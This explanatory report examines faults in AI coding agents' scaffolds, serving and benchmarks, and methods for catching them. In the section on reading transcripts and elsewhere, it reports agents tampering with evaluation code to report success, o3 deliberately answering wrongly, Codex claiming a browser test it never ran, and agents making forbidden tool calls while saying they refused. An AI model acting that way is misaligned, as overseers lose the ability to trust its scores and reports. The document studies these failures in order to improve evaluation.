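A scaffold resends the whole conversation with every request, so the server caches a processed copy and normally has to process only the newest part. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, quotes the Claude Code team as saying that it builds its whole scaffold around this cache and treats a low rate of reuse as an incident.

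The server deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described an extreme case in which a user returns after an hour to a 900,000-token conversation. The server then has to process the whole conversation again, which uses a significant part of the user's allowance.

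Anthropic's idea was to shorten the conversation at that moment, since the server had to reprocess it anyway. Suppose a session contains ten blocks of reasoning when the user leaves for lunch:

1. On the first request after the break, Claude Code tells the API to keep only the latest block, number 10. This makes the request smaller, as Anthropic intended.
2. On the next turn, Claude Code should stop clearing, so that the model keeps block 10 and the new block 11. Because of the error, it repeats the instruction, and the model loses block 10.
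3. On the turn after that, the model loses block 11. This continues until the user closes the program.
4. If the user sends a message while the agent is using a tool, Claude Code treats that as a new turn. The model then loses even the reasoning behind the step it is working on.

The agent's edits, commands and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could carry on, but its reasons for those actions were no longer there. The conversation might show that the agent had changed a file, for example, but not that it had considered and rejected a simpler fix. Users noticed that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

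The error also increased the computation that requests needed. A cache can normally reuse a conversation only up to the first point where it differs from the stored copy, so removing a block of reasoning forces the server to process everything after it as new text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly. The change was meant to save tokens on one request, but it probably wasted tokens on each later one. It should also have lowered the cache's reuse rate, which the team monitors, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether any alert went off.

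### Why reviews and tests missed the faults

The caching change passed several human and automated code reviews. It also passed unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and end-to-end tests, which run the whole program. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day without identifying the problem, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The error was hard to catch in testing partly because it occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour. A benchmark trial normally runs without a break, so even a very large number of trials would not have triggered it. The error also depended on how Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's reasoning interacted.

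Two unrelated experiments made the error harder to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Many staff were using a separate version for trying out new features.

Some users routinely return to idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post named after Anthropic's, Willison (2026) says he had 11 open sessions that had been idle for an hour or more. He estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

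Even if an ordinary coding benchmark had triggered the error, the score might have barely changed. Without its earlier reasoning, MiniMax's M2 model lost far fewer points on SWE-bench Verified than on a customer-service benchmark. Claude models may respond differently, but short, self-contained coding tasks are probably a poor test for this kind of fault.

Anthropic missed the harm from the word limits because its set of evaluations was too narrow. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limits in its next release.

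Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation, say how many others it ran, or explain whether 3% means three percentage points. A difference of three points can take thousands of trials to detect reliably. The same result in two models makes a chance drop less likely, but the evidence for blaming the word limits is still weaker than the evidence for blaming the caching code, where engineers found the error.

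### What users and outside analysts reported

Anthropic says it began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some customers felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Some cancelled their subscriptions. LeadDev quotes a software executive who welcomed the explanation but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

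InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic cleared old reasoning to cut its own costs and used waiting time as an excuse. Anthropic mentions cost as well as delay, but describes the saving as one for users. Users' savings and Anthropic's are hard to separate, because each token that counts against a subscriber's limit also uses Anthropic's computing capacity. Another commenter objected that a company that has published benchmark results with one system prompt shouldn't change the prompt without telling users.

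Nolan also cites outside measurements, but they are weak evidence of a decline. The head of a security firm reported that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan doesn't explain how. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, but the figures for two older Claude models were 51% and 50%.

The most detailed outside evidence is an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which InfoQ attributes to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. A text with the same figures, by benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, explains that Claude itself produced the analysis from the user's own logs. It found that the agent had begun to edit files without reading them first:

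| Period | File reads per edit | Edits without a recent read of the file | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The dates of these symptoms don't fit well with the three causes that Anthropic identified, although InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the caching error and none of the period with word limits.

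The analysis attributes the decline to a different change, which hid the model's reasoning from users in early March. Cherny, replying as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, says that this affected only the display and did not reduce how much the model thought. He points instead to medium effort, which he was then still defending as a "sweet spot" for most users, and to a change that came with the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, when Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think.

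That February change fits the timing much better, and there is some direct evidence that it caused trouble. In a separate discussion, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. The model had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning but had been correct on turns where it reasoned at length. He said the team was investigating. Anthropic's list of three causes may be incomplete, since it doesn't include the February change.

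The session logs are inconclusive because the user's work changed at the same time. The user ran one to three sessions at once in February and more than five, spread over ten projects, in March. The percentages for the early period also imply only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last period, so a few unusually careful sessions could account for much of the early result.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies deliberately making its models worse. To check for rationing, the session analysis estimated how much the model thought at different hours. From 8 March, the estimates were 18% lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what the users had expected. The analysis still presents rationing as a possible explanation because the estimates varied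 more from hour to hour than before.

### Serving faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude's replies had got worse because of faults below the scaffold. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong in the software that runs the models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
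- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server began to make unlikely tokens probable. A user who asked a question in English might get a few Thai characters in the reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- In the same week, Anthropic changed the code that chooses each token. This exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

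A workaround had been hiding the third fault, which was in the compiler. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a related problem, in which the most probable token occasionally disappeared. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause of that problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that this would expose the deeper compiler fault.

Benchmarks missed these faults partly because they were intermittent. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score on a test of single questions by less than one point, even if every misrouted request failed. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Some users were affected much more than average, because the system tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the same server. About 30% of Claude Code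 users had at least one message misrouted.

A developer could have told the two sets of faults apart by changing one layer at a time. In 2026, running the same model through the API in another scaffold would have avoided all three problems. In 2025, switching scaffolds would not have helped, but switching hosts might have. Misrouting on Amazon's service peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults didn't affect outside hosts.

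### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex after releasing the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. Its own use of the product and its main product statistics showed nothing wrong. A team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults and some changes in how people used Codex, but no single large fault.

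Compaction was probably the most important of these. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the history and continues from the summary. In OpenAI's tests, performance declined with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions were using compaction. After several compactions, the agent could be working from a summary of a summary. OpenAI changed the software to avoid this and added a warning about long conversations.

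Another fault made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. The team found no regression across several weeks of Codex releases, starting with 0.40, or in two months of changes to its prompts. OpenAI also moved its staff to the same setup that customers had, as Anthropic would do six months later.

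The comparison of versions missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by Fitch, an outside developer, reports that it shipped in version 0.43.0 on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. A security measure ran before the main program and changed the environment variables, the settings that tell other programs where to find things. Commands that Codex ran could then behave differently from the same commands in the user's own terminal, with no error message.

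Fitch says the fault appeared only in released builds and only on computers set up in certain ways. OpenAI's tests would have missed it if they ran on computers set up differently. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

### How common these faults are

No one has measured how often scaffold faults make deployed agents worse, but two studies from 2026 cover parts of the question. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what they call agent-reactive bugs, which appear only when the model gives a particular response that the scaffold's code handles badly. In one example from Google's Gemini-CLI, the model wrote a valid description of a code change, with backticks around some words. The scaffold passed the description to the command line, which treats text in backticks as a command, and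 those words disappeared.

Chen and colleagues collected 32,373 reports from the public issue trackers of two agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Software filters removed requests, questions, bugs that didn't involve a call to the model, and reports with little discussion. Two researchers then spent about 150 hours each on the remaining 3,037 and classified 255 (8.4%) as agent-reactive. The share was similar across the projects, from 7.5% for Gemini-CLI to 11% for CrewAI.

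The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 reports, was a silent error, where the agent seems to work normally but the result is wrong. In one Codex session, compaction produced a summary that left out the edits already made, so the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user. In another, Codex described testing a website in a browser, but it had no permission to use browser tools and no record of running the test. The other symptoms were crashes (71 reports), error messages in place of a reply (34), endless retries (33) and freezes (9).

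The scaffold often determined how a failure appeared. When a model called a tool with an unexpected value, LangChain usually crashed, while Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model, which might then repeat the mistake in a loop. Silent errors made up 68% of the Codex reports but 11% of those for LangChain. A strict scaffold may therefore look less reliable simply because its failures are easier to see.

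Users and developers often disagreed about what was at fault. In two-thirds of the reports, users blamed the scaffold or wrote a fix for it. Developers accepted a scaffold fix in 24% and said the model was responsible in 15%. In the rest, they took no clear position or didn't respond. After Codex overwrote one user's changes to a file, the user suggested that Codex check whether a file has changed before editing it. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the solution had to come from the model.

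The 8.4% is a share of much-discussed bug reports, not a failure rate for agents. It probably understates silent errors, since people report only what they notice. It also includes faults that were there from the start and leaves out some that made a working agent worse. For example, Claude Code's caching error wouldn't count, because an idle hour triggered it, not the model's response. The study did not cover Claude Code, whose source code is not public.

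The other study, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found no significant gain over 35 releases of one scaffold, Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code. The researchers ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score.

Much of that range could be luck. The two runs of a task agreed 87.7% of the time, and at that rate the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically differ by about 10 points. The observed difference was 16 points, so some of the variation is probably real. It is harder to say which updates mattered. The paper tentatively links the largest gain between neighbouring releases, 7 points, to a five-line change in how the model picks its words, but luck would produce a gain of about that size somewhere among 34 comparisons.

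The evidence on token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used an average of 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used nearly 668,000. Newer releases started with a prompt about 8% longer and took 18% more turns. The two effects multiply because every extra turn includes the longer prompt. One release used 52% more tokens than the version from the day before and still solved 26% of tasks. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the tools' output was presented to the model.

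These results come from one scaffold with one model, and the ten-minute limit on each task may have hurt the newer releases, which took more turns. But Qwen Code's release process is typical of such tools. The five scaffolds the researchers surveyed had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Every harmful change the researchers traced in Qwen Code had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code ran correctly but not how well the agent worked. The researchers suggest that developers leave out tests of agent performance because of their cost, and a team that releases ten versions a week could hardly run thousands of trials on each.

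## Which checks find these errors, and how well do they work?

Few teams can run thousands of trials for every release, but some useful checks don't need a model. One is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail nearly every task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

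### Before a run

An agent that does nothing passes some tasks because some simulated customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses these requests, so the grader checks that the database is unchanged. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%, less than the agent that did nothing. An agent that recites the whole database would pass another 2% of tasks, because their graders only search the reply for specific text.

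Trivial agents like these cost almost nothing to run, and they show how high an agent can score without any ability. But they only reveal graders that are too lenient, and only if the fault is easy to trigger. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive whose contents agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could score 100% by replacing the tests with ones that always pass, but running an agent that does nothing would not expose this problem.

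Reference solutions can reveal graders that reject correct work. Anthropic advises developers to write a working solution for each task and confirm that every grader accepts it. If a grader rejects it, either the task is impossible or the grader is broken. Passing this check doesn't show that the grader would accept a different correct solution. In SWE-bench, the reference solution for each task is the original developer's fix. Even the overly strict tests accept it, because the developer wrote them to match it. A second solution by someone who has read only the task description would be a better test, but it takes more expert time.

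Zhu and colleagues combined checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part asks whether an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability in question, and another asks whether the grader's verdict matches real success. A third covers how developers report results, including known flaws and statistical uncertainty. When the researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found problems of the first kind in seven, problems of the second kind in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. They measured the effect of several faults:

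| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as refusing | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (web browsing) | Graders ignore irrelevant extra text, and an AI judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
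| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from rechecking the work of real agents, whereas the τ-bench figure is what an agent could gain by doing nothing. An agent that attempts the tasks may gain much less from that fault.

The best evidence that the checklist helps comes from CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess is correct, then learns the answer from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the pause command but didn't check that the database had executed it, which raised scores by 32.5 points. During trial runs, the researchers also noticed that agents always passed another type of attack, because they could reach a supposedly forbidden server directly through the test's own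 network. Blocking this lowered success rates by 10%. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 points. They wrote the checklist and applied it themselves, so it's unclear how many of these faults another team would find with it.

The checklist also covers only a benchmark's design, not what happens when someone runs it. Liu points out that a benchmark could satisfy the checklist while its leaderboard contained all four errors he found in HAL and τ²-bench.

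### During a run

Liu proposes that leaderboards show the graded fraction, the share of trials that reached the grader, next to each score. HAL's entry for its Generalist scaffold would then have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". The ungraded 49% of trials might all have failed or all have passed, so readers could tell that the true accuracy was between 30% and 79%. Liu's regrading put it at 43%. This check takes a few lines of code, but it can't detect trials that were graded incorrectly.

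He suggests a similar check for costs. The harness would count each model call once and report the ratio of the total in its logs to that figure. A ratio of exactly two would have exposed HAL's doubled costs.

Evaluators seldom publish this kind of information. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped alongside the score. One repository handled failures in two ways, so the researchers counted 51 cases:

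- 31 dropped failed runs without showing a count
- 11 absorbed failures into the score
- 9 logged failures somewhere, but not beside the score

Comparisons between scaffolds depend on how missing patches are scored. SWE-agent and Agentless ran the same version of GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out. Counting them as failures is fair if the agent gave up, but not if the evaluation software crashed.

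Training software has the same problem. Masters and colleagues found that the Verifiers library gives a reward of zero when the reward code crashes. Under GRPO, a zero given to a correct answer this way has the same effect as a false negative. TRL, another library, marks the reward as missing before it compares the attempts. If developers counted grader crashes, they would see the problem before training on the false zeros.

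Evaluators should also publish memory and time limits, since Anthropic's score on Terminal-Bench rose by 6 points when it removed its memory limit. Anthropic adds that trials that share a limit can fail together, so ten failures may come from one overloaded machine rather than ten independent mistakes. Files left over from earlier trials can instead raise scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from those trials.

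### Reading transcripts

A transcript can show why a trial passed or failed. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has looked into the evaluation and read some transcripts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, turn this habit into a method. They read hundreds of transcripts, compared what they saw with reports from other evaluators, and sorted the ways a score can misstate ability:

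| Score | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Looking up answers | Agents found solutions to security puzzles on blogs |
| Too high | Shortcuts | An agent "reproduced" a paper's figure by reading text files instead of running the code |
| Too high | Tampering | Agents changed the evaluation code to report success |
| Too low | Deliberate underperformance | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised |
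| Too low | Obstacles in the environment | Installing missing Python packages raised a security score by 10% |
| Too low | Grading errors | A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on METR's tasks by 16% |
| Too low | Refusals | Models declined security tasks, and the graders recorded failures |

Transcripts can also reveal harmful actions that a pass rate hides. In one evaluation, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

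Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question before reading transcripts, because the question determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases should try not to miss any, since a person can quickly dismiss false alarms about such a rare event. Someone estimating how often a fault affects scores has to keep both misses and false alarms low. Kirgis and colleagues then recommend confirming that the transcripts include everything needed, such as the agent's full instructions, and testing the labels against human judgments on transcripts that weren't used to write the criteria. The last step is to compare passed and failed trials, because cheating that occurs only in failed trials, for example, doesn't inflate the score.

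They tried this on τ-bench's airline tasks with 13 models, in four steps:

1. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these to write criteria for telling a benchmark fault from an agent's mistake.
2. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the airline's policy, the answer key and transcripts of failed trials. The two models judged whether the agent had followed the policy and the customer's instructions, and whether a fault in the benchmark best explained the failure.
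3. They checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the answer key broke the airline's own policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.
4. They removed the 25 faulty tasks and recalculated pass^5 (success in all five attempts).

The average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure is 52% of the new one, which is why Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark "under-elicited" the agents' ability by nearly 50%. The two averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so agents almost never passed the same faulty task five times in a row.

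Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks instead of fixing them, so the increase does not show that agents could have solved 40% of those tasks if someone had repaired them. They also started by looking for tasks that agents failed, and removing the hardest half of any benchmark raises the average, even if every task is sound. But the evidence for many of the faults is strong, because an agent can't be expected to follow a policy that the answer key contradicts. A separate review by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same 25.

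The analysis was also one-sided, because the AI judges looked only for failures that should have been passes. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. An agent that did nothing would probably pass many of these, and passing ten would match the 40% average. Also testing trivial agents would show how many of the passes on the remaining tasks require any skill.

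Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but on the same 13 tasks, customers were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the rules. That difference would matter to a company choosing between them for customer service.

### When the grader writes in the log

Liu objects that transcript analysis assumes a transcript shows only what the agent did. Most of HAL's airline records also contain the grader's actions, so anyone who studies them is partly studying the grader, especially in runs where the agent did the least. Kirgis and colleagues used the same benchmark and harness, but Liu doesn't claim that the grader's actions changed their results.

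His remedy is to label every action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. The grader should also replay its reference solution in a separate environment, or at least record those actions in a separate list. Without labels, someone has to work out the source of each action afterwards, as Liu did by matching the stored actions to the model's tool calls.

Evaluators can give the same complete transcript different scores if they apply different rules. Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each result, containing the full record of each trial, the scoring rules, and a list of everything those rules left out. To show why the rules matter, they rescored existing results without running any agents. Switching between two kinds of grader changed scores on τ-bench by as much as 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On two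 simpler benchmarks, which test short programs and science questions, different scoring code changed the results by one point or less.

Their largest change, 20.9 points, comes from a different definition of success. On MLE-Bench, which uses old machine-learning competitions, 34.2% of entries beat the median competitor and 13.3% won a gold medal. Both figures are correct, but a reader has to know which one a developer is reporting.

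Researchers can also use saved records to answer questions that the original evaluators didn't ask. Masters and colleagues looked at 4,855 safety-benchmark trials in which the agent's written reply was safe. In 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, usually while telling the user that it refused.

Graders change over time, so Liu recommends reporting every score with the version of the grader and task data that produced it. This makes changes visible, but it doesn't show which version is right. When maintainers regrade old results, they should publish the scores from before and after, as τ²-bench's maintainers did for its banking tasks. The regrading command should also stop, instead of just printing warnings, if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original. Liu also suggests putting a list of known errors inside each downloadable archive,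 because people who already have the data may never see a notice on a website.

Rollout cards and source labels do not stop a developer from publishing only its best results. They also depend on someone examining the records. HAL's records were public, but its errors remained until Liu recalculated the scores.

### Before a release

A product team also has to check whether a change has made its agent worse. Regression tests suit this because the agent normally passes almost all of them. Under the formula for comparing two pass rates, detecting a fall from 98% to 95% takes about 580 trials of each version, compared with 2,900 for a fall from 80% to 77%. But tasks an agent nearly always passes are usually easy, so a change that only harms its hardest work may not lower the pass rate.

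Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues the line-by-line ablations that exposed the harmful word limits. If each comparison needs 1,100 tasks, as in the earlier example of a three-point drop, testing each line of a 50-line prompt takes about 55,000 trials. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, two or three lines with no real effect would also appear to matter.

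Removing prompt lines one at a time can miss harm that several lines cause together. If two lines each make the model write too little, removing either one may change nothing. Anthropic reports that its word limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing combinations may sometimes be necessary.

The company also announced changes to how it releases Claude Code. More employees will use the same version as customers. Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable will go through a "soak period", a wait in which problems can appear, and then a gradual release.

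Some of these measures suit the March and April faults better than others. A soak period would give sessions time to sit idle long enough to trigger the caching error. Having employees use the public version might have helped less, because most sessions on that version didn't show the error either. A gradual rollout limits how many people a fault affects, but someone still has to notice it. Anthropic acknowledges that data from real use often has no correct answer to compare with, and that user complaints are sparse and tend to be about severe problems. User ratings can also mislead, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o.

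Anthropic compares its methods to slices of Swiss cheese, because one method catches faults that another misses. This works only if the methods have different gaps, and the tests that missed Claude Code's caching error probably had the same gap.

Anthropic has published no measurements of how well its new release process works. Liu showed only that his proposals would have exposed errors he already knew about. Trivial agents, the checklist, transcript analysis and ablations have all found real faults, and researchers have measured how several of those faults affected scores. But none of this work compares teams that use a check with similar teams that don't, so it can't show how many faults a team would avoid by adopting a check.

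### Assigning blame

Once a check finds a problem, a developer has to decide whether to change the model, the scaffold or the grader. The AI judges in the τ-bench study made part of this decision, since they had to distinguish an agent's mistakes from faults in the benchmark.

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

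A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kirgis and colleagues flagged exactly half of the tasks by hand, so any other reviewer would agree with them 50% of the time by chance. Their published counts give these values:

| Compared with the manual check | Tasks flagged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's manual review | 24 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 80% | 0.60 |
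| GPT-5 | 35 | 72% | 0.44 |

Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the researchers almost as well as another team of people did. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it attributed failures to the benchmark too often. Sonnet found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, and GPT-5 found 23. The researchers saw the models' verdicts before doing their own manual check, which could have inflated the agreement. Amazon's list is a more independent test, and Sonnet flagged all 24 tasks on it.

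Finding the exact step where an agent went wrong is much harder. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a simple AI judge that read the whole transcript at once identified the right step in only 2% to 4% of cases. AgentScope, a more structured method that weighs evidence from the whole run to separate the original mistake from its consequences, identified the right step in 28% to 31%. It named the right type of failure in 42% to 46% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% for the simple judge. Even with AgentScope, a developer who changed whatever it identified as the cause would usually be changing the wrong thing.

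Training a judge to locate agents' errors can make it look better than it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges trained on a benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but they had learned to look for where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which happened to mark the error in that benchmark. When the researchers added more reasoning about the task after that spot, the judges' accuracy fell by up to 99 points.

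*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) divides a scaffold's jobs into seven layers, so that a failed run can be linked to something a developer can edit, such as a prompt template, a tool description or a configuration file. This helps organise the search for a fault, but a plausible explanation still needs testing.

An experiment is usually more convincing than a judge's opinion. Grading the same saved attempts with a corrected grader isolates the grader's effect, which accounted for the last 17 points of Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench. Running the same model in another scaffold tests the scaffold. Both the grader and the scaffold can be at fault, as they were on CORE-Bench, and a developer who then settled on a single label such as "scaffold error" would stop looking too soon.

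### How much of the checking can AI do?

AI is already good at finding contradictions between the parts of a benchmark. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instructions, reference solution, grading code and environment settings, and asked them to look for contradictions. In a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the models found a task that required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, while the grader searched for the drugs' ordinary names. Human reviewers had missed this error in several rounds of checks. The benchmark's creators later confirmed it, along with 11 other faults.

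Tu and colleagues estimated how many faults the models miss by using 50 biology tasks that experts had already reviewed, correcting 24 separate problems. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of these problems exactly, and five models together identified 20. The whole audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

The five models together also produced 383 findings, including duplicates, many of which did not match anything on the experts' list. Reviewing the unmatched findings took less than an hour and revealed five groups of likely faults missing from the list. In one task, all five models noticed that the reference solution left out two samples that the instructions never mentioned.

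*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13% for mathematics and 14% for coding, where answers are easier to check, but above 40% for medicine and safety.

The 25.7% figure covers tasks the audit flagged, and people confirmed only a small sample of them. The best test used Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had fixed 21 problems without seeing the audit. An audit with Opus 4.6 found exactly the same problem in 14 of those cases. The researchers also reviewed 11 findings by hand on tasks the maintainers had not changed, and judged 8 fully correct. If that rate held for all the flagged tasks, a noticeable share of them would be sound, though the audit also misses real faults.

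Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. As with τ-bench, part of the rise may come simply from removing hard tasks.

OpenAI used both AI agents and engineers to review tasks in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. For the faults that the agents reported, the engineers chose overlapping categories in 74% of cases. The engineers found several faults in one task more often than the agents did. The agents also reported fewer low-coverage tests, perhaps because spotting one requires imagining a wrong solution that nobody has submitted. Including some tasks that OpenAI's filter had not flagged would have shown what the filter missed and whether the engineers were too ready to call a task broken.

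AI can also review the scaffold's code. After finding the caching error in Claude Code, Anthropic gave the faulty changes to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. This suggests that newer models can catch faults that people and older models missed, if they can see enough of the system. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories.

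This was one known error in changes that Anthropic had already identified as faulty, and the company reports no false-alarm rate. In routine use, a reviewer sees mostly harmless changes. If one change in 100 contained a serious error, and the reviewer caught 90% of these but also flagged 5% of the harmless changes, only about 15% of its warnings would be real. Engineers might start to ignore the warnings.

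Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that an AI checker needs its own checker, and so on without end. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is a poor agent can still be useful for checking transcripts. The τ-bench results support using a model for a first pass, but not for automatic decisions. A team that deleted every task GPT-5 flagged would have lost 12 sound tasks along with 23 faulty ones.

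Two of the audits, by Tu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, also used a model to judge whether the AI auditor's findings matched known faults. A lenient judge would make the auditor look more accurate than it was, so Tu and colleagues checked by hand every exact match behind their main result and found no mistakes. This was practical because the AI had already reduced the work to a short list with evidence attached.
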